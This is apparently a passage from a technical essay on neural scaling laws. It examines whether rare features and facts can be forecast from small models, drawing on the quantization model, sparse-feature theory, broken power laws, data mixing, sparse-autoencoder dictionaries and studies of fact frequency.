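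A forecast can fail when the bottleneck changes. Suppose the corrected Chinchilla formula is exactly right, and a developer trains every model on 10 billion tokens. The developer subtracts the irreducible loss of 1.82 nats and fits a power law to the two smallest models.

| Parameters | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Actual reducible loss | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.77 | 0.46 | 2.23 | used in fit |
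| 100 million | 0.80 | 0.46 | 1.25 | used in fit |
| 1 billion | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 100 billion | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

The two smallest models mainly lack parameters, and the three largest mainly lack data. The forecast for the largest model is less than half its actual reducible loss. Fitting a floor as well would correct the forecasts for models trained on 10 billion tokens, but the floor would be 2.28 nats instead of 1.82 because it would include the data penalty. The fit would then overestimate the loss of any model trained on more data.

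If 10 billion tokens contain too few examples of a rare feature, larger models trained on the same number of tokens will not learn it, even if their average loss has fallen smoothly so far.

When a model sees each token once, training steps are hard to separate from data, because more steps mean more tokens. If the model trains on the same text several times, extra steps can help it learn without new examples, until the lack of new examples limits what it can learn.

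### What the data-dependent exponent measures

Bahri and colleagues use geometry to explain the exponents in the resolution-limited regime. They assume that inputs vary in only d independent ways, even if each one is a long list of numbers, so the inputs lie on a d-dimensional surface, or manifold. Halving the distance between neighboring examples takes 2^d times as many examples, so with D examples the distance shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the model joins the examples with roughly straight pieces, its loss falls at least as fast as the fourth power of this distance, and the exponent is typically 4/d.

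Networks trained on artificial data of known dimension closely matched this prediction, but the relation was less clear for standard image datasets. On this theory, the data exponent of 0.37 in the corrected Chinchilla fit would correspond to a dimension of about 11. In the quantization model, the same exponent corresponds to a frequency exponent of 1.58. The data exponent alone cannot show which interpretation is right, and the geometric one does not rank features by frequency.

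Other image experiments suggest that the data exponent depends more on the inputs than on the distinctions a model has to learn. When Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 categories of an image dataset into broader ones, the exponent did not visibly change. Adding noise to the images of a similar dataset affected it strongly.

Researchers can also misidentify the regime. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data for the MIST family of chemistry models. It concludes that the models are in the variance-limited regime for size, so data is now the main bottleneck. But for deep networks, the exponent of 1 in Bahri's theory applies to width. The number of parameters grows roughly as the square of width, so the matching exponent for parameters would be about 0.5. Even an exponent of 1 for width would not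 show that the models are variance-limited, since strong superposition produces the same value.

### Features that never appear in training

*Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) studies a model in which the bottleneck is often a lack of any examples of some features. Each input has a long list of possible features. The k-th feature is active with probability k^(−s), and its squared size when active is k^(−v), so rarer features can also be weaker. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the active features. The learner receives N fixed random mixtures of the features and adjusts one weight for each mixture.

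If a feature is never active in the training examples, they contain no information about its weight. For s above 1, the expected number of features that appear at least once in D examples is approximately:

K(D) = Γ(1 − 1/s) × D^(1/s)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which equals 1.77 for s = 2, so a million examples would contain only about 1,770 different features. The number of different features also determines the interpolation threshold, the point at which the learner has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. With sparse features, the threshold is at about 1,770 parameters, compared with about a million if every feature were always active.

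The loss has a different exponent on each side of the threshold:

Too few parameters: α_N = s + v − 1

Too few examples: α_D = (s + v − 1)/s

Sous and Winer confirmed these exponents in simulations with s = 2 and v = 1.3, where they are 2.3 and 1.15. With a million examples, going from 100 to 1,000 parameters would reduce the parameter penalty by a factor of 200. Well past 1,770 parameters, adding more would barely reduce the loss, because the remaining loss would come from features absent from the data. Near that threshold, the loss rises before falling again, a pattern called double descent. Stopping training early or penalizing large weights can smooth this peak. A forecaster who fitted only models below the threshold would fail to predict both the peak and the plateau.

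When all features are equally strong, v is 0 and this learner has the same exponents as the quantization model, even though it has no indivisible skills, or quanta. A loss curve with those exponents is therefore not evidence for quanta.

Dividing α_N by α_D gives s, whatever the value of v. The original Chinchilla exponents give s = 1.21, and those for computer code give s = 1.63. The corrected Chinchilla exponents give s = 0.95, which is outside the range where the two formulas apply. When s is 1 or less, the model instead predicts that both exponents equal s + v − 1. Zipf's law (s = 1) with v = 0.35 would produce two exponents of 0.35, close to the corrected fit. The slope would then show how quickly the features' strength falls with rank, and a forecaster using the quantization model would mistake it for information about frequency.

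Unlike a language model, the learner in these experiments minimizes squared error and cannot change its features. When Sous and Winer added a fixed nonlinear layer, the exponents for parameters and data changed but still differed from each other. They note that training with only a few passes over the data, as in most language-model pretraining, might partly or entirely hide the effect of sparsity.

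### Separate clusters or one large one

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) suggests when the exponent should depend on frequencies and when on dimension. Brill uses percolation theory, which describes how random connections form clusters. He places all possible inputs on a grid and connects two neighbors if the same function gives the right answer for both. Each connected cluster is a subtask that a model can learn as a unit.

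If only a small fraction of neighbors are connected, the data consists of many separate clusters. At a critical fraction, cluster sizes follow a power law, and for high-dimensional data the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to k^(−2), so s is 2 in the notation of the quantization model. Above the critical fraction, one giant cluster contains most of the data, and the exponent depends on its dimension, as in Bahri's theory. Brill thinks language may be below the critical fraction because it involves so many different tasks, but he has not measured this.

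A model learns a cluster gradually. Each large cluster has an internal dimension of about 4, and the error on it falls as n^(−c/4), where n is the number of effective parameters the model devotes to it. For a ReLU network, c is about 4, which is on the border between the two kinds of scaling. In that case, the best model divides its capacity among clusters in proportion to 1/k. With a million effective parameters, it would cover about 89,000 clusters, the smallest of them only crudely. A forecast for a rare cluster would therefore need a level of accuracy as well as a threshold.

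Brill predicts a data exponent of 0.5, compared with 0.37 in the corrected Chinchilla fit. The predicted parameter exponent is 1 if effective capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, or 0.39 if it is proportional to width. The second value is close to the fitted 0.35, but this match is weak support because the theory does not determine which conversion is right.

Simulations on 50 randomly generated sets of clusters matched the predicted loss curves well, but only after Brill fitted a separate factor for each cluster, the number of examples needed to use one unit of capacity. These factors ranged from 1 to about 20, even though the same random process generated all the clusters. If natural features vary as much, a threshold calibrated on one feature could be about 20 times too high or too low for another feature of the same frequency.

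### When parameters and data are both scarce

The quantization model's thresholds assume that only the scarcer resource matters. To compare this assumption with others, let n_N be the number of quanta a model has room for and n_D the number it has enough data for. The reducible loss could then be proportional to any of the following:

Hard minimum: min(n_N, n_D)^(−(s−1))

One outer exponent: (1/n_N + 1/n_D)^(s−1)

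Additive: n_N^(−(s−1)) + n_D^(−(s−1))

The Chinchilla formula uses the additive form. Michaud has proposed a formula with one outer exponent, and the version above uses the exponents of the quantization model. Since n_N is proportional to N and n_D is proportional to D^(1/s), all three forms give the same loss exponent for N when D is unlimited, and the same loss exponent for D when N is unlimited.

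They differ when both are finite. The table converts the loss under each form into the number of quanta a model would have learned, assuming that s is 1.35 and that models learn quanta strictly in order of frequency.

| Room for | Enough data for | Hard minimum | One outer exponent | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 14,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 100,000 | 91,000 | 35,000 |
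| 100,000 | 100 million | 100,000 | 99,900 | 78,000 |

In the first row, a model would learn the feature at rank 40,000 under the hard minimum or the single outer exponent, but not under the additive form. Under the hard minimum, N and D each have a fixed threshold. Under the single outer exponent, the requirement is 40,000/n_N + 40,000/n_D ≤ 1, so the threshold is a curve. A model with room for 80,000 quanta would need enough data for 80,000, while one with room for 400,000 would need enough data for only about 44,000. Adding parameters lowers the data requirement, but never below the amount needed for 40,000 quanta.

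Researchers could compare the forms by training a small model on more and more data and measuring the gap between its loss and the loss it would reach with unlimited data. Once data is abundant, Bahri's variance argument predicts that ten times more data removes 90 percent of this gap. With s = 1.35, the single outer exponent predicts a reduction of about 82 percent and the additive form about 45 percent, while the hard minimum leaves no gap. Kaplan and colleagues designed their formula, which also has an outer exponent, to satisfy the variance argument.

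The single outer exponent is also consistent with Videau and colleagues' finding that extra data helps larger models more than the additive form allows. This finding favors formulas in which parameters and data interact, but many formulas have that property.

### How a good fit can hide missing skills

Even the right formula would not guarantee that a model learns every feature in the forecast. Michaud has pointed out that a model could permanently miss a fixed share of quanta without any change in its loss exponent. The derivation starts from the quantization model, where the k-th quantum has frequency k^(−s)/ζ(s). Suppose a model never learns quanta M, 2M, 3M and so on. Their total frequency is:

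(1/ζ(s)) × (M^(−s) + (2M)^(−s) + (3M)^(−s) + …) = M^(−s)

The equality holds because factoring M^(−s) out of each term leaves 1 + 2^(−s) + 3^(−s) + …, which is ζ(s) by definition. This part of the loss never disappears.

The model can still learn the other quanta. Suppose it has learned all of these up to rank n. Beyond rank n, one quantum in every M is unlearnable, so the learnable ones make up a share of approximately 1 − 1/M of the remaining frequency. The loss is then:

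L_n ≈ a + (b − a) × [M^(−s) + (1 − 1/M) × n^(−(s−1))/((s − 1)ζ(s))]

As before, a and b are the losses on a token with and without the quantum needed to predict it. The exponent is still s − 1, but the floor has risen by (b − a)M^(−s) and the coefficient of the power law has changed slightly. The model also uses no parameters on the quanta it skips, which changes the coefficient again but not the exponent.

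| Quanta never learned | Share of tokens affected, s = 1.35 | Rise in floor if each use costs 3 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4.5 percent | 0.13 nats |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 percent | 0.006 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 percent | 0.0003 nats |

A model that missed one quantum in a hundred would have a loss floor only 0.006 nats too high. That is less than half the standard formula's average error on the runs by Videau and colleagues, and far less than the difference between the two published floors for the Chinchilla runs. No one knows the true unpredictability of text well enough to recognize the extra loss. Small models from the same family would probably miss the same quanta, so a fit to them could predict a larger model's loss almost perfectly even if the forecast for a missing skill was entirely wrong.

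### Curves that bend

Some curves change slope as models grow, and a single power law cannot describe them. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one bend, it is:

y = a + b × x^(−c_0) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c_1 f)

Here, y is the error or another measure of performance, and x is the resource that researchers increase. The constant a is the limit of performance, b sets the overall scale, and d is where the bend occurs. The slope is c_0 well before the bend and c_0 + c_1 well after it. A small f makes the bend sharp. Each further bend adds another factor of the same kind, and a negative c_1 can make the curve turn upward, as in double descent.

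Caballero and colleagues compared extrapolations from this formula with those from four simpler ones. Their formula was the most accurate on 69 percent of image tasks and 75 percent of language tasks, while no other formula was best on more than 14 percent of either. With enough bends, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so only its extrapolations are evidence for it. Most of these extrapolations started from data that already included the region around a bend.

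The formula was much less useful when it was fitted only to data from before a bend. In one experiment, Caballero and colleagues trained transformers to add four-digit numbers and averaged more than 1,000 runs for each dataset size. The curve became steeper at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate it accurately only when the fit included datasets of at least 720 examples.

The formula shows why. Suppose c_1 is 1 and the largest run is at half the scale of the bend. If f is 1, the bend has already lowered the reducible error by a third. If f is 0.1, it has lowered the error by only 0.01 percent, which ordinary variation between runs would hide. If a model learns a rare feature abruptly, the error would change this little beforehand, even if researchers measured it only on the tokens where the feature matters.

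A single best-fitting curve is unreliable where the scaling trend might bend. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most extrapolation methods produce only a point estimate and develops a Bayesian alternative. A range of plausible curves would express the uncertainty better, but its width would depend on which bends the forecaster considered plausible beforehand.

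### When the training data changes

The forecasts above also assume that each feature is equally frequent in the small runs and the large one. Brill's derivation, for instance, requires uniform random sampling. He notes that pruning examples from large clusters or adding examples to small ones might make the loss fall faster than a power law. Developers often change feature frequencies by combining sources in chosen proportions, filtering out documents or repeating some text.

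Suppose medical text makes up 1 percent of the training data, and a feature helps on one in 100,000 medical tokens, so its overall frequency is one in 10 million. Under the earlier calibration, a feature with a frequency of one in a million needs 1 billion tokens and 100 million parameters, so this feature needs 10 billion tokens and about 550 million parameters. If a new filter removes 90 percent of the medical text, the feature becomes ten times rarer and needs 100 billion tokens and about 3 billion parameters. If the filter removes every document that contains the feature, the model can't learn it at any scale.

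Changing other parts of the training mixture can also move the threshold. In the linear network studied by Huang and colleagues, the width needed to learn a rare task also depends on how many features the common task has. A developer who replaced simple text with more varied text could therefore delay the learning of a rare feature without changing how often it appears.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that the amount of knowledge a model acquires from a data mixture can change abruptly as the model grows or as the proportions of the mixture change. It also reports a power-law relation between model size and the threshold frequency for learning, including for knowledge taken from Wikipedia. Such a power law could support forecasts across mixtures, but a small change in proportions near a transition could have a much larger effect than a smooth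 fit would suggest.

Repetition causes a different error, because D no longer equals the number of distinct tokens. Suppose a developer trains a model on 250 billion distinct tokens four times, for a total of one trillion. A feature with a frequency of one in a billion would come up 1,000 times, but in only 250 distinct examples. For a fact whose wording hardly varies, four passes might be almost as good as new text. For a skill such as arithmetic, the model might memorize the 250 examples without learning the general procedure. Repetition also cannot supply a feature that is missing from the distinct text. A forecast for repeated data therefore needs both the number of distinct examples of each feature and the number of times the model sees each example.

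## Can the features and their frequencies be measured in advance?

To make a calibrated forecast, researchers need to know the frequency of a feature that small models have not learned yet. They can search the training text for the feature, or they can look inside a trained model and count how often each of its features occurs. A text search doesn't require a model, but it finds only features with a recognizable wording. Looking inside a model makes it possible to detect a feature across many wordings, but only if that model has learned it.

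### Searching the training text

A feature's frequency is easiest to measure when the feature corresponds to a name. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic estimated how often chemical elements appear in text by searching for each name with a space on either side. The search counted the verb "lead" as the metal and would have missed any name followed by a comma.

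Some of these errors cancel because the calibrated forecast uses only the ratio between two frequencies. Missing a third of the mentions of each element, for example, does not change the forecast. For the same reason, researchers can count mentions instead of the tokens on which a piece of knowledge helps prediction, as long as the ratio of mentions to such tokens is about the same for both features. False matches do not cancel. If 19 of every 20 matches for "lead" are the verb, the estimated frequency is 20 times too high, and the forecast of the data needed is 20 times too low.

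Measuring the frequency of a rare name also requires a large sample. If mentions occur independently, an estimate based on 100 of them has a standard error of about 10 percent. Finding 100 mentions of a name that occurs once in a billion tokens takes, on average, 100 billion tokens of text. A simple search can cover that much, but running a model on every token takes far more compute.

Skills are much harder to count than names. Addition may appear in text as an equation, a restaurant bill or the last row of a table, and no list of search terms would cover every form. Code errors also take many forms. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature in one of Anthropic's models that responds to misspelled variable names, division by zero and text passed to a function that expects a number. It responds to the misspelled variable in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling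 in an English sentence. Another feature responds to the names of functions that perform addition, even when they do so by calling a second function. These functions can have any name, so a search for particular words would not find these uses.

A language model could read a sample of text and mark every use of a skill. But if the skill helps on one token in 100 million, the model would have to read about 10 billion tokens to find 100 uses.

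### Grouping predictions by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues tried to find skills without specifying them beforehand. Their method groups tokens according to how training on each one would change the model. If a model uses the same parameters to predict two tokens, the gradients for those tokens should point in similar directions.

The method calculates the gradient of the loss on each token and scales it to a length of 1. It then measures the angle between every pair of gradients and uses a standard clustering algorithm to group tokens whose gradients are separated by small angles. Each cluster should correspond to one skill, and its size should show how often the model uses that skill.

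Michaud and colleagues applied the method to the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, 19 million of them outside the layers that handle the vocabulary. They chose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, which means it gave the correct token a probability of at least 90 percent. They left out tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the text.

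Many of the clusters made sense. Most grouped predictions of the same token in similar contexts, but some reflected a more general rule. In one, the model continued sequences of numbers, so the correct token varied.

The quantization model predicts that cluster sizes follow a power law with the frequency exponent s. Nobody knew how many clusters to look for, so Michaud and colleagues repeated the analysis with many different numbers and measured the slope of the envelope of the resulting curves. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, cluster sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24. They had expected 1.08, based on how loss fell with model size across six Pythia models.

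They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and called the measurement "quite imprecise". Some of the curves did not look like clean power laws. On the artificial parity tasks, where s was known to be 1.4, the method gave about 1.1.

The agreement with theory is weak evidence. The expected value of 1.08 comes from a fit that, like Kaplan's, has no loss floor. The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 would give an expected value of 1.35, which is also within 0.2 of the measurement.

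The uncertainty is also large for forecasting. The table shows how many more parameters a network would need, under the quantization model, to learn a feature a thousand times rarer than one already learned.

| Frequency exponent s | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| 1.04 | 770 times as many |
| 1.24 | 260 times as many |
| 1.44 | 120 times as many |

Even a precise version of this method could not find skills the model lacks. Michaud and colleagues chose tokens with a low loss partly because a model that cannot predict a token has no mechanism for predicting it, and so nothing to cluster. They also assumed that each token depends on a single skill, though they considered this unrealistic.

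Sample size is another obstacle. If a skill is needed on one token in 100 million, finding even ten uses of it would take about 1 billion tokens. The number of pairs to compare would then rise from 50 million to 500 quadrillion.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder avoids comparing every pair of tokens. It learns a dictionary of directions in a model's internal representation and describes each token's representation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers usually call these directions features, but we call them entries here because an entry may not correspond to exactly one of the model's own features.

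Let x be the list of numbers that represents a token at some layer of the model. The autoencoder first calculates how active each entry is:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i)

It then uses these activities to reconstruct x:

x̂ = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

The vector e_i detects entry i, and d_i is the direction that the entry adds to the reconstruction. The numbers c_i and the vector b are adjustable offsets. Training minimizes the average over many tokens of:

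|x − x̂|² + λ × (f_1|d_1| + f_2|d_2| + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second part penalizes activity, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of entries for every token, and the entries would be hard to interpret. The penalty includes the length of d_i because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making f_i small and d_i long.

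Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The autoencoders' dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the representation. The reconstructions therefore missed up to 35 percent of the variance, some of which may come from features that have no entry in the dictionaries.

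Many entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues called these dead.

| Entries | Dead | Live entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2 percent | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35 percent | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65 percent | 12 million |

Some of the dead entries might represent very rare features. An entry active on one token in 12 million has a 43 percent chance of never being active in a sample of this size.

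### Which concepts gained an entry

The researchers tested whether a dictionary had an entry for a concept by giving Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recording the five entries most active on the last token. Sonnet described what activated each entry, and a person judged whether any description specifically indicated the concept. A description of mid-20th-century physicists with the wording "especially" Feynman just barely counted, but one with "such as" Feynman did not.

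Chemical elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a dictionary entry, while rarely mentioned ones did not. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports similar results for cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Larger dictionaries had entries for rarer concepts, and the threshold frequency for having an entry was similar across categories.

The frequency at which a concept had a 50 percent chance of an entry was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries, or slightly below one in 12 million for the largest dictionary. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live entries, the curves for all three dictionaries nearly coincided. If this relationship continues to hold, a dictionary would need about a billion live entries to have about a 50 percent chance of including a concept mentioned once in a billion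 tokens.

These thresholds apply to the autoencoder, not the language model. All three dictionaries describe the same version of Sonnet, so training a larger autoencoder did not change the model. Sonnet could name every London borough and dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. A forecaster who assumed that Sonnet could name only the boroughs with features would have been wrong about the rest.

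The missing concepts might still be present in the reconstruction through combinations of other entries. The paper notes that one entry for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

It is also unclear whether the threshold depends on how often an element appears in Sonnet's training text or in the autoencoders' training text. The two mixtures were similar, so an element that was rare in one was probably rare in the other. Training an autoencoder on text that mentions rare elements unusually often could separate the two explanations. If entries appeared for those elements, Sonnet must already have represented them, and the earlier autoencoders must have failed to learn them.

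The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* distinguishes two probabilities. The first, which Anthropic measured, is the probability that a concept is present when its entry in the autoencoder's dictionary is active. The second is the probability that an autoencoder finds a feature at all, given that the feature is important. The second matters more for forecasting, but measuring it requires an independent list of the model's features.

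### Using entries to count a skill

A dictionary entry can be useful to a forecaster even if the dictionary is incomplete. If a large model has an entry for code errors, researchers can run the model on a sample of text and count how often that entry is active. This gives them the frequency of a skill that they could not count by searching the text. They can then test the theory by checking whether smaller models learn the skill at the predicted scale, but this would not give them the frequency of a skill that no existing model has.

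The count depends on how active an entry must be to be counted. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes an entry that is most active almost always when the text refers to the Golden Gate Bridge, but that also responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. A low cutoff would include those landmarks, and a high one might miss some references to the bridge. The researchers found it difficult to measure how reliably an entry is active when its concept is present, so the number of missed uses is largely unknown.

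An entry can also be active without improving the prediction of the next token. Researchers can test whether it does by setting its activity to zero and measuring how the prediction changes. Testing every entry on every token is slow, so Anthropic often used a faster approximation to choose which entries to test. In the examples Anthropic examined, the approximation had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects.

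In principle, one could estimate the frequency exponent s by counting how often each entry in a dictionary is active. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ranked entries by frequency in two autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, frequency fell with an exponent of 0.74 in a dictionary of about 16,000 entries and 0.57 in one of about 32,000.

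They suggest that, if entries matched features one to one, these slopes would imply a loss exponent of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula makes the loss exponent s − 1, where s is the slope. For s between 0.57 and 0.74, that exponent is negative, which makes no sense for a loss that falls with scale. The slopes therefore do not support the estimate. Doubling the size of the dictionary also changed the slope considerably, so the slope at least partly reflects the autoencoder rather than the text.

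### One feature, many entries

As a dictionary grows, an entry can also split into several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Anthropic's smallest dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. But not every new entry came from a split. The two larger dictionaries had a group of entries about earthquakes with no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

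Splitting makes a feature's frequency depend on the dictionary. If the eleven San Francisco entries divided the original entry's uses equally, each would be eleven times rarer. Under the calibrated forecast with s = 1.35, learning each one would then take eleven times as much data and about six times as many parameters, even though the text and the language model had not changed. A forecaster would have to decide whether knowledge of San Francisco counts as one feature or eleven, because the autoencoder's output does not determine this.

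The problem is worse if a feature has a continuous range of values. The time of day, for example, could correspond to points around a circle, a simple feature manifold, instead of a single direction. An autoencoder can represent the circle with a few entries or with many that each cover a short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath found that an autoencoder could use dozens of entries on an artificial circle before its loss stopped improving.

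They adapted Brill's theory of how a model divides its capacity to calculate how an autoencoder would divide its entries. Suppose a dictionary has n entries and gives n_k of them to the k-th most common feature. If the error on each feature falls as n_k^(−β), the total loss is proportional to:

p_1 n_1^(−β) + p_2 n_2^(−β) + …

The loss is lowest when one more entry would help every represented feature equally, which makes n_k proportional to p_k^(1/(1+β)). With p_k proportional to k^(−s), there are two cases:

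β > s − 1: the number of features found grows as n

β < s − 1: the number of features found grows as n^((1+β)/s)

In the second case, the common features still take up most of the entries as the dictionary grows. With s = 1.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger would capture only five times as many features.

A single manifold can cause this. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold, every other feature needed only one entry, and s was 1.5. When β was much smaller than 0.5, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

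These equations also offer a different explanation for Anthropic's threshold rule. In the first case, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as n^(−s), which is close to 1/n only if s is close to 1. In the second case, it falls as n^(−(1+β)), which is close to 1/n if β is small, whatever the value of s. The rule therefore doesn't determine s. Concepts could follow Zipf's law and the autoencoder could find them efficiently, or their frequencies could fall faster and common manifolds could use up most of the entries.

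It is unclear whether real autoencoders have this problem. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath found that the loss could keep falling beyond 10,000 entries on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the center. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. But when the distance from the center also varied, the loss stopped falling after about two entries per dimension, so a six-dimensional feature would use only about twelve entries.

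The second arrangement may be more realistic, because features can be active to different degrees. A post on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, argues that a linear representation allows multidimensional features but constrains their geometry, partly because a change in a feature's intensity must correspond to scaling its representation.

If many entries covered the same manifold, their directions should be very similar. Gemma Scope had few such entries. In some of its autoencoders, 10 to 100 entries had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbor, but in the one examined closely, the neighbors were dead. Close neighbors were more common in an autoencoder for an image model, although they could have been duplicates. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath leave the question open because no one knows the true feature frequencies or the shapes of the manifolds.

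### Whether models of different sizes share features

Even a complete list of a small model's features would help forecast a larger model's features only if the larger model kept them and added others. If the larger model instead organized its features differently, a feature measured in the small model might have no counterpart in the large one.

Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues that scaling laws cast doubt on the idea that different models learn the same features. Kaplan and colleagues had found that performance depends mainly on the number of parameters and only weakly on a model's shape. Katta therefore compares two models with the same number of parameters, training data and loss. Model B is twice as wide as Model A but has a quarter of the layers. If features are universal, both models should learn the same F features.

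| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Width | m | 2m |
| Layers | ℓ | ℓ/4 |
| Parameters, proportional to | m²ℓ | m²ℓ |
| Total dimensions across layers | mℓ | mℓ/2 |
| Features per dimension, each in one layer | F/(mℓ) | 2F/(mℓ) |
| Features per dimension, all in the same layer | F/m | F/(2m) |

Katta divides the features among the layers, as in the fifth row, so Model B has to fit twice as many into each dimension. A result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, implies that more features can fit into each dimension if they are active more rarely. Katta concludes that Model B's features must be rarer. But frequency is a property of the text, which is the same for both models. On this argument, either the models have different features or superposition does not fully explain how they represent them.

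The compressed-sensing result gives only a minimum width, so the contradiction does not follow. In Katta's notation, recovering n features that are each active on a share q of inputs requires a width of at least about −nq ln q, up to a constant factor. Katta treats this minimum as the width a model actually uses. If q is one in a million and the constant is 1, a model can have at most about 72,000 features per dimension, so Model A could have 1,000 and Model B 2,000 with the same frequencies.

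Dividing the features among layers is also questionable, because each layer of a transformer adds to a running representation, so a feature can remain present through many layers. If all the features had to be present in a middle layer at once, as in the last row of the table, Model B would have half as many features per dimension as Model A, and the argument would support the opposite conclusion.

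Katta considers a rule in which the number of features grows with the square of the width, but thinks it would require a completely new compression scheme. However, the toy networks with strong superposition already strongly represented about m²/2 features. If each layer had its own features, both models would have m²ℓ/2 features. Universal features and superposition can therefore both be compatible with the scaling laws, although this does not show that features are universal.

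Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, measured how much models have in common by looking for "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same inputs in independently trained models. They ran about 10 million tokens through two models and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite model.

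The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent of about 0.5 to 0.7. These exponents imply that a 50-fold increase in neurons, as in this range, would produce only 7 to 15 times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match would fall to 14 to 31 percent of its initial value. Image models showed a similar pattern, while untrained networks had few matches and no consistent trend.

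Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model of limited capacity. The most important features have mostly dedicated neurons, so the same neurons appear in different models. Less important features share neurons, and each network can mix them differently. As models grow, the number of features with their own neurons increases, but more slowly than the number of those that share neurons.

If this explanation is right, rarer features are harder to recognize from one model to another. However, the shared neurons became more specialized in larger models, with more of them responding to code and mathematics. In one test, their activity identified text from a particular area of code almost perfectly. Such neurons could help researchers count specialized text that can be worded in many ways.

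The share of matched neurons could fall without models sharing fewer features, because two models could represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons, which this method would miss. In Anthropic's smallest dictionary, 82 percent of the entries sampled did not correlate above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers, so comparing individual neurons could miss most of the features that autoencoders find.

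The comparisons also paired models of roughly equal size from different families. They show that two large models have more neurons in common than two small ones, but not whether a large model keeps the features of a small one. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* found that models of different sizes learned tasks in a similar order. This is closer to what a forecaster needs, but it concerns task performance, not internal features. A direct test would match features between small and large models of the same family and check whether the features found only in the large models are rarer than the shared ones.

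## Can scaling fits predict when a model will know a rare fact?

A model's knowledge of facts is easier to forecast than most of what it learns. Researchers can estimate a fact's frequency by searching the training data for the names involved, and they can test whether a model knows the fact with a short question. If frequency and model size are ever enough for a forecast, they should be enough for facts.

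### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They found these documents using entity linking, software that matches different forms of a name to a single database entry. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

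The counts were rough because many matched documents didn't state the fact. In a sample of 300 that the researchers read, 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant. Counts of documents that mentioned just one of the two names were worse, and had no correlation with accuracy on questions where fewer than five documents mentioned both.

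Accuracy rose steadily with the number of shared documents. The largest BLOOM model (176 billion parameters) correctly answered about 25 percent of questions with around 10 documents and more than 55 percent of those with around 10,000. People who could read the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, so rare questions were not simply harder.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. For the second run, they chose 100 questions from each frequency range and deleted all the matching documents, which removed about 30 percent of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents, but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had seldom answered those correctly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that frequency matters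 for common facts, but it provides little evidence either way for rare ones.

The same relation appears within a single training run. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed six checkpoints of an OLMo model and found that the log of a fact's frequency strongly predicted recall across languages. The correlation appeared early and grew stronger with training.

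### The quintillion-parameter forecast

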